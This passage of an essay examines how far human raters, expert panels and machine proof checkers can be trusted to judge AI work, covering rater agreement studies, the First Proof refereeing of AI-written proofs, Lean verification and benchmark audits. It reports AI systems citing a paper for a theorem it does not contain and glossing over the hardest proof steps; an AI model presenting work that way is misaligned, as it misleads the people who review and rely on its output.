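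Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If five of ten raters prefer short answers and five prefer long ones, they will split evenly whenever they compare a short answer with a long one. Alpha would be about −0.1, even though all ten voted as they meant to. A developer can check for this by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again some weeks later. People with different tastes will mostly repeat their votes, while people who guessed will not. Someone with a fixed misconception will also repeat their vote, however, so the test can help identify guessing but can't show whether a consistent rater is right.

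### Labelers and researchers judging summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured how often hired labelers and the project's researchers agreed, both within and between the two groups. On pairs of summaries written by the same model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), so the two rates may not really differ. Chance agreement would be 50%, so a rate of 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46.

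Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of them had presumably learned in discussion of faults they had missed, but discussion can also spread one person's taste to the rest.

On pairs that several labelers had judged, combining votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% for a single labeler to 77% for the most common of three labels. This is about what we would expect if people made mistakes independently. Suppose every pair had a right answer and each person, researchers included, independently found it 83% of the time. Two people would then agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three would be right on 92% and agree with a researcher on 78%. A panel that was always right would agree with a researcher on only 83% of pairs, because the researcher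 would be wrong on the rest.

That calculation treats whatever the two groups tended to agree on as the right answer, so it does not show that labelers were right 83% of the time. The researchers had also taught their own preferences to labelers by telling them during training which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept only labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

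The researchers still usually collected only one label per pair, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. They also found that leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least did not make the reward model more accurate.

### Crowd workers with a scoring guide

A detailed scoring guide doesn't guarantee agreement. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots help people stay in control of their lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. Its AI judges started from ten points and deducted set amounts for listed faults. The researchers then gave 468 crowd workers materials as similar as possible to the AI judges' and collected about five ratings for each of 900 responses. Alpha between one worker and the mean of the others was only 0.320.

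OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' mean score better than the workers did, with an alpha of 0.583. This doesn't show that o3 was more accurate, because individual workers' scores are very noisy, and a steadier judge with similar standards will be closer to the average whether or not the average is right. Pairs of AI judges agreed with each other even more, at 0.72 to 0.80, but Kohli's experiment showed that such judges can share many errors.

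When Sturgeon and colleagues inspected cases where crowd workers and the AI judge disagreed, they tended to side with the AI. They suspect that the workers lacked time or knowledge, and say that crowd workers are not a source of ground truth. One part of their benchmark tests whether a chatbot corrects misinformation. For this part, they planted a false claim in each user's message and told the AI judge which claim it was. Whether a reply corrects that claim is largely a matter of fact, so researchers could use these items to test whether the workers who agree most with others are also the most accurate.

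### Two experts on cancer research

Experts can also disagree. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to plan and analyse research on which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Two experts scored the 21 outputs on a seven-point scale without knowing how the AI had produced them. Twelve outputs came from agents that had a package of medical research instructions and tools, and nine from models without it.

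The outputs produced with the package scored 5.50 on average and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points. But the two experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, and their intraclass correlation was −0.15. The outputs' average scores were so close together that, even with a gap of only 0.67 on a seven-point scale, the experts did not agree on which outputs were better, as in the second worked example. Yao and colleagues explain the negative figure in the same way and call their results exploratory. They also work for the company whose package they tested, which is another reason to want a larger, independent study.

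Scoring separate aspects of the work didn't solve the problem. The experts' ratings of methodological quality, based on questions about study design, statistics and similar matters, had an intraclass correlation of 0.02. Four biomedical reviewers without specialist expertise, two per output, had correlations of 0.11 on quality and 0.45 on how risky the outputs seemed. Their preferences also differed from the experts'. For the model Kimi K2.6, the package raised the non-experts' scores by 1.68 points but did not raise the experts' scores. This comparison involved only three outputs.

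More raters would make the average score steadier. If a single rating has an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With the non-experts' agreement at 0.11, 33 raters would be needed for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. Even then, this would show only that another 33 people like them would give similar averages. The researchers did not check whether the genes and biomarkers that the AI proposed were biologically valid, so the study provides no evidence that either group's scores reflect good science.

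### Trained writers and general readers

Expertise made a much clearer difference in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which compared expert and lay judges of literary writing. Twenty-eight trained writers and several AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The same writers and 131 lay judges then compared human and AI passages with the same content, without knowing who or what had written them. Three writers and five lay judges voted on each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

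The researchers first gave the AI models examples of an author's work in the prompt. They then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on each of 30 authors' books. The table shows the share of pairs in which the majority chose the human passage.

| | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Better writing, prompted AI | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | 72.0% | 52.7% |
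| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The two groups disagreed most about the prompted AI's writing. Lay judges often favored passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice and imagery and more often quoted particular lines. Experts also agreed with one another far more than lay judges did, with kappas on writing quality of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22.

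The experts may have agreed partly because they had similar training. All but one had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing, and all lived in the United States. In later interviews, some began to doubt their standards after learning they had preferred AI passages. One worried about having looked mainly for readability. The study has no independent measure of good writing, so we can't tell whether preferring the AI passages was a mistake. For the question about style, judges could compare each passage with the author's original, but how closely it matched was still their own impression.

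### Professionals and physicians

Professionals judging work from their own fields also disagree fairly often. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people in 44 occupations to compare AI work with a human professional's. The tasks took professionals seven hours on average, and each comparison took graders over an hour. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. These figures give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

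Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance, which makes 70.8% hard to interpret. If graders never called a tie and picked each side half the time, unrelated votes would agree 50% of the time. If they never called a tie and the AI's work lost 80% of comparisons, unrelated votes would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers attribute this to weaker models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, which is plausible, but chance agreement would also rise as a model lost more often. They argue that alpha, which corrects for chance, is less directly applicable because their graders' scores are ordered (loss, tie, win). But versions of alpha exist for ordered scores, and the researchers' formula already measures the disagreement that alpha would correct for chance.

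Graders also had to weigh several qualities at once. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. The graders wrote down their reasons, which a developer could use to check the claimed errors, but the agreement rate alone is not evidence that the graders were right.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, splits the judgement of a response into separate criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, 262 of whom worked on the project. To check its automated grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgements on whether a response met a particular criterion. That is about two judgements per case, so when two physicians disagreed, there was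 usually no third vote to settle it. The AI grader's agreement with physicians ranked between the 51st and 88th percentiles of the physicians, depending on the topic.

This comparison shows that the grader applies the criteria about as a typical physician does, but not whether the criteria reward the best advice. Two physicians may agree that a reply told the patient to go to hospital even if the patient would have been better off at home. Physicians also failed to improve on the newest models' responses when they could use them as a starting point, as measured by these criteria. Some physicians were therefore setting standards for answers they could not have improved, and only patients' outcomes could show whether those standards were right.

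### A public vote on style and substance

Visitors to Arena, also known as LMArena, vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Usually only one person votes on each pair of answers, so the votes can't be used to measure how well voters agree, but they can be used to study what voters reward. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula so that models' scores excluded any advantage from them. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment is imperfect because extra length can be padding or useful detail, and the formula treats both the same way.

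Arena's developers, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), had also compared voters with experts in *Chatbot Arena*. The experts were graduate students who judged a sample of the response pairs that voters had judged, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with each other somewhat more often than with the voters. The researchers attributed this difference mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and the experts' own disagreements mainly to prompts with no single right answer. Fact-checking ties this comparison more closely to correctness than the others, though the experts were still giving preferences rather than marking answers against a key.

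### What raises agreement

Agreement between raters seems to depend at least as much on the kind of question as on who answers it. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) collected 20 datasets of human judgements and, where several people had judged the same items, compared individual raters with the panel's combined verdict. On questions with fixed categories, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.27 for the safety of chatbot conversations to 1.0 on one dataset about reasoning. It was 0.74 for whether a summary was consistent with its source.

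Such figures can be inflated if the combined verdict includes the rater's own vote, as it appears to here. When three people toss coins, each matches the majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5 even though they agree only by chance. Sturgeon and colleagues avoided this by comparing each worker with the mean of the others. Because studies calculate agreement in different ways, it is unwise to rank fields by their published figures.

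Within individual studies, expertise clearly raised agreement on literary writing and probably did so on Arena, but the two cancer experts agreed with each other no more than the non-experts did. Discussion greatly raised the researchers' agreement on summaries. Written guidance raised agreement less reliably. Crowd workers agreed poorly even with a scoring guide or definitions, perhaps because they still had to decide things like whether a reply was too vague. I expect a rubric to help most when it asks about something a rater can point to, but testing this would require the same raters to judge similar outputs with and without one.

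Higher agreement between raters does not reliably come with higher accuracy. On Wen's programming task, raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with one another than with whether the programs were correct, and a developer without tests would have seen only the agreement. Disagreements about mathematical proofs are more likely to be settled, because others can check the step that a referee objects to.

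## Expert panels on AI-written mathematics

Mathematics offers expert panels unusually good conditions, because a proof is either valid or invalid and most research problems have a few experts who have spent years on similar ones. But AI systems have begun to prove theorems that these experts tried and failed to prove, so mathematics also tests how well panels can judge work their members couldn't produce.

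A panel's job is easier when someone has already solved the problem, and a project called First Proof began with such problems. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians posted ten research problems with unpublished solutions and gave AI companies and the public a week to attempt them. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers had no formal grading process, only an online message board, and soon found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

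Claims of success from this first batch were hard to rely on. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts found only two correct. OpenAI said that, based on expert feedback, at least six proofs by its own unreleased models had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI had collected the feedback itself during a week-long sprint, and its chief scientist conceded that the methods left a lot to be desired.

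### Ten solved problems and 30 referees

For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. One expert checked each of these human proofs.
2. Four AI systems attempted all ten problems, with 24 hours and no human help. Each answer could be up to 12 pages long.
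3. The organisers gave the answers random animal names to hide which system had written them, and sent each one to two or three of the 30 referees. Answers that looked more intricate got three.
4. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point, but had to make their own judgements.
5. The editors read the referees' reports and gave each answer a single verdict.

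Referees gave each proof one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. To choose between minor and major revisions, referees asked whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone checking the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however badly written.

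One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check and improve the work. A technical fault stopped one harness from answering one problem, which left 39 answers. This table counts the editors' verdicts.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
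| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen answers passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. Momus's developers say that timeouts corrupted some of its runs.

The referees seem to have agreed on most grades, since the editors' summaries describe a split over the grade for only two answers. On one, a referee wanted minor revisions and another thought the proof essentially flawless. On the other, the referees debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject it. The editors chose the lower grade both times, and neither choice affected whether the answer passed. The referees agreed much more closely than the two experts on cancer research did, but they talked to each other during the meeting, so their reports were not fully independent. Some answers were close to the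 line between passing and failing, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

Passing sometimes depended on what counted as an answer. One problem asked for which values of a probability *p* a certain inequality always holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved it for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and found counterexamples for most values above 1/3. All three referees recommended minor revisions because the mathematics was correct and partly new. Another problem asked for a description of what some numbers count (a combinatorial interpretation). Three systems gave different correct descriptions, and the referees thought some were more natural than others.

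### Reading a proof when you know how it should go

Several referees had evidently seen the contributor's own proof, since they compared the AI's proof with it. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the second problem, seems to have been on the panel for it. The problem resembled a theorem he had recently published, and one referee complained that a bibliography listed older papers but not the referee's own, calling the omission "pretty shocking."

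Knowing a solution helps a referee in two ways. If the referee knows the true answer, any attempt to prove the opposite must contain an error, and two of Momus's answers failed this way. The referee also knows which step is hard and can check it first. This was especially useful because the AI systems often explained the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed over the most difficult ones. On a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence), ChatGPT wrote clearly and at length about easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited "standard arguments".

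The contributors of a problem about randomly disturbed equations needed four to five weeks and people with different specialities to solve it. ProofCouncil's proof took a different route and established a somewhat stronger result along the way, so the referees had to do more than compare it with the known solution. All three rated it essentially flawless.

ChatGPT's answer to the same problem contained an error that only a specialist is likely to notice. It cited a published theorem as holding *everywhere*, when the theorem holds only *almost everywhere*. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, for instance, but infinitely many are rational, so a proof that needs every number to be irrational fails. The problem ChatGPT was answering was difficult only because of such exceptions. A panel of good mathematicians from other fields might well have approved the answer, because the argument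 was otherwise orderly and had a reference at the point where it went wrong.

Another kind of misleading reference appeared in ChatGPT's answer to a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth. ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain. The theorem was essentially the one ChatGPT had to prove, and ChatGPT deduced the result from it in a few lines. All three referees noticed the false citation.

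Many of the objections identified errors that were easy to confirm, and the one-objection rule suits such errors. Momus's answer to Guth's problem stated two inequalities about pairs of four-dimensional boxes. One referee pointed out that doubling every side of both boxes multiplies the left-hand sides by 16 and the right-hand sides by 32, so the inequalities can't hold at every scale. On another problem, referees constructed a counterexample to a lemma that the UCLA harness relied on.

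Other objections were harder to settle. The ProofCouncil answer that split the referees between major revisions and rejection included a claim that a key fact was already in the literature. The referees established that it wasn't, which left a gap in the proof. They spent a lot of time trying to prove the fact themselves and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work, so they didn't know whether anyone could fill the gap.

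We don't know how often the referees approved a flawed proof, because their verdicts were the only standard of correctness. The organisers published the answers and the referees' reports, so other mathematicians can look for errors that the panel missed. First Proof could also estimate the false positive rate by including a few proofs with known but hard-to-spot mistakes. This would work only if the referees didn't know which proofs these were and the mistakes resembled those that AI systems make.

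### What the checking costs

Thirty referees spent two days on 39 answers, or about one and a half days of expert time per answer. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, though much of that is presumably waiting. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls grading an AI's solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

AI judges would be cheaper than human experts, but they tend to be more lenient. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with graduate training spent over 1,000 hours grading AI solutions to 272 university-level problems. Seven AI models then graded the same solutions. The experts passed 67.7% of them, while the most lenient model, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. These models are no longer current. The study also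 treats the experts' scores as correct, so it would not reveal errors that both groups missed.

For its third batch, tested and graded in October 2026, First Proof used a scoring rule meant to reduce the number of bad proofs that referees had to read. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and submitting nothing scored zero. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof with an estimated 30% chance of being correct has an expected score of −0.4, so the system should submit nothing. It should submit only when it estimates that the proof is more likely correct than not.

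*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results, counting a score of at least 0.5 as correct. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven and a harness called MerLean four. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted nothing on five problems and solved three of the other five. Humanize, a harness built on a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none, although all its submissions had to be read.

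The referees also scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, much as Coyne recommends. In the second batch, a correct proof that failed to credit other people's work could get the same grade as one with a small mathematical error, but readers can tell the two apart by their separate scores. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, though nine of the ten were correct. Bad writing therefore didn't stop the panel from recognising correct proofs. But the proofs were fairly short, and every problem had a known human proof of at most 12 pages.

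### Theorems that are new to everyone

Referees of a new theorem have no earlier solution to compare it with, and may not know whether the theorem is true. Some new results are still easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented in July 2026, saying he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials to send each point to another point. It says that if such a map has a certain property, which people can calculate, then another polynomial map can reverse it. Mathematicians can verify a counterexample by calculating that the map has the property and that it sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. They don't need to know how anyone found the map.

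OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released on September 8, was much harder to check. The problem is to determine whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems*, several mathematicians call the 166-page proof virtually unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Referees need to know this to decide what to check most closely, and they had no human solution to learn it from.

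However, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and that version had passed the check.

### What Lean checks, and what people still have to judge

In Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the basic rules of logic, the axioms, or results already proved. It checks long proofs as strictly as short ones and rejects "by standard arguments" in place of a proof. To use its imaginary theorem by Guth in Lean, ChatGPT would have had to prove the theorem or declare it as an assumption, which others could detect.

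But the kernel checks a proof only against the statement it receives. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their code defines a prime as any whole number above zero. The proof is then trivial, because every even number is the sum of two equal halves. Lean would correctly accept this proof even though it has nothing to do with primes, so a person who knows what a prime is has to read the definition.

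People also have to judge whether the Lean proof and the written proof are the same. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

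The finding probably doesn't invalidate the theorem, but it gives readers less reason to trust the paper. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the code, provided that its statement of the theorem is correct. Someone who wants to reuse a method from the paper can't rely on the code, because the computer has not checked that method. Referees would still have to go through the 166 pages, and they might be less inclined to do so because the result is already accepted.

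The most thorough public check so far concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes, he published Lean code and a four-page note but no paper. The code was about 17 million lines long. A day later, volunteers announced that they had full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

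1. *The statement is right.* Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
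4. *The proof is valid.* Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check is in effect a panel of machines. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another, so the versions' errors should be much less correlated than those of Kohli's nine AI judges. But all the versions could still approve a proof of the wrong statement, because they would all receive the same statement.

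Only the first check depends mainly on people's mathematical judgement. It was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and famous, and experts had vetted it before this proof existed. The best use of an expert panel on a very long proof is probably to check the statement and its definitions, while machines check the proof itself, which here is 17 million lines long.

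The volunteers' verdict addresses only whether the result is true. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard welcomes the result but notes that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines. That is less than half a percent of the original, but still a lot to read.

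Adamczewski and Bloom use Lean instead of referees. Their benchmark consists of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and a system scores only by proving or disproving one in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other systems solved none. People exercise judgement at the start, when they choose the problems and translate them into Lean. A mistranslation could let a system score by proving something trivial, so the translations deserve as much scrutiny as an answer key.

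### More proofs than referees

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, including progress on the Riemann hypothesis that preceded Alpöge's proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Mathematicians who had advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings.

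Refereeing 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time at First Proof's rate of one and a half days per answer. It would surely take much longer in practice, since First Proof's answers were at most 12 pages long and its referees had human solutions for comparison. Many of the October results are also in specialised fields, where few people are qualified to judge them and most of those who are already have other work to review.

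OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within days because of an elementary error. It also amended several others whose mistakes had invalidated their results, as Information Age (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had formalised about 300 of the main results in Lean, and Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the three withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean screens out such errors, but three papers are too few to establish that it does. The elementary error also suggests that no expert had read those papers carefully before release.

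A mathematician quoted by Information Age found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Editors can normally do this without much harm, because the author then has to rewrite the paper, and little is lost if nobody does. It's harder to ignore an unreadable paper that may settle an important problem. Referees who insist on clarity may discard a true theorem, but otherwise they have to do the work of explaining it themselves. Referees would have the least work if the paper's producer explained it, perhaps by stating at the beginning which steps are new and giving a separate Lean check for each one.

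OpenAI's latest claim would be even harder to judge. On October 26 it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins physicists' understanding of the universe, "exists" as rigorous mathematics. OpenAI has given the unpublished 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who say they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

Length alone makes this a hard task. If every page has ten steps and a reader misjudges one step in 10,000 at random, the reader has a 32% chance of getting through all 1,147 pages without a mistake, compared with about 99% for a 12-page proof. At ten pages a day, reading the proof would take 115 days. If the five members divided it, each would have about 229 pages, but only one person would check each page, and all five could miss an error in how the parts fit together.

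Keeping the proof private makes the committee's job harder, because outsiders can't look for errors or confirm the ones that members report. The choice of physicists may also matter because, according to Hindustan Times, many physicists already assume that the theory exists, since its predictions match the data. People who expect a conclusion to be true may be slower to question a step that leads to it, so the five could all miss the same error, though they won't necessarily be lenient. Adding a few mathematicians who doubt the result would make the panel more varied. A complete Lean version would relieve the committee of checking every step, but its members would still have to decide whether the code's definition of "exists" is the one the problem requires.

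## Panel verdicts checked later, and work where no check comes

The committee reading the Yang–Mills proof has to reach a verdict before outsiders can check it. Similarly, panels that judge research plans or new test questions often have to decide before the evidence that would settle the matter exists. Researchers can still find out how good such verdicts are by recording them and comparing them with the evidence once it exists. This lets them study raters on real work instead of tasks that a time limit makes hard.

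Delayed checks can mislead if people follow up only the work that the panel approved. Suppose a funder backs 20 of 100 proposals and 12 of the 20 succeed. The funder learns that 8 approvals were mistakes, but not how many of the 80 rejected proposals would have succeeded. The later check may also be another panel's opinion, and both panels could make the same mistake.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

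For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing wrote research ideas, and 79 reviewers scored these alongside an AI system's ideas without knowing where each idea came from. They judged the AI's ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing whether a human or an AI had proposed them. The table shows the average scores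 out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. The final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less once they saw the results.

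The researchers who carried out the AI's ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas, so they may have done a worse job. But reviewers gave both groups almost identical scores for code quality and for keeping to the original idea. Six of the AI's ideas also lost an attractive feature, human rating of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

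The fall in the AI ideas' novelty score is odd, because running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Other researchers could have published similar work in the meantime, but that could also have happened to the human ideas, whose novelty score hardly changed. At least one panel therefore misjudged how new the AI's ideas were, or let its general impression of a project affect the score.

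Reviewers of the plans often assumed the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Suppose a paper would deserve an 8 if its method worked and a 3 if it didn't. With a one-in-five chance of success, the plan has an expected score of 4, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8. A developer could avoid this error by asking reviewers separately how valuable success would be and how likely it is.

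In this study, reviewers overrated the effectiveness of the AI's ideas by about 1.9 points and that of the human ideas by only 0.05. Overrating all the ideas equally would have done little harm, because the best would still have ranked highest. Adding reviewers who shared this uneven tendency would not have corrected the ranking. The gap may differ for other systems and subjects, because the AI relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and all the ideas were about prompting language models.

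### Mistakes that experts left in test sets

AI developers often have experts vet the questions they use to test models. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in programs and automatic tests check the fixes. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

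OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults, most often tests that required details the problem never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct program that gave the function another name would fail.

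The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct programs make a problem harder to pass, so they are probably more common among the problems that models fail. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, and there may be others among the 362 it did not cover. The audit was also less likely to find tests that accept wrong programs, because those make a problem easier to pass.

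Those 82 problems matter a lot when models are strong. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, which is higher than the best score at the time, 80.9%. Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, apparently because the solutions were in their training data.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, had more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the June update, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer who doesn't solve it again could easily miss a wrong answer. The AI-assisted review worked much like the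 critiques described earlier, with people checking the faults it flagged.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by subject experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. Using an AI literature-search agent and outside experts, FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The benchmark's developers later did their own check and reported a lower error rate of 18%.

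Reviewers of the original questions had little chance of catching these errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

The developers also wanted questions that the best models failed, and selecting for these can raise the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions and the developers discard those, 190 sound questions remain. Most of the 50 faulty questions will also remain, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If all 50 remain, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Some of the "wrong" answers that AI verifiers accepted in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's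 tests on this benchmark may therefore have been right.

The audits show that qualified experts can approve material with many errors when they lack the time or means to check it fully. People wrote most of the material in these three test sets, so the audits don't measure how accurately experts judge AI work.

### Two committees reading the same papers

Peer reviewers also judge mostly human work. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that Leike used as an example, has twice sent a sample of papers to two independent committees. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) reports that in 2014 the committees both accepted 22 of 166 papers, both rejected 101, and disagreed on the other 43.

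The committees therefore agreed on 74% of the papers. Since each accepted about 26%, they would have agreed on 61% by chance, which makes kappa about 0.33. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a similar result from 2021, although the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold.

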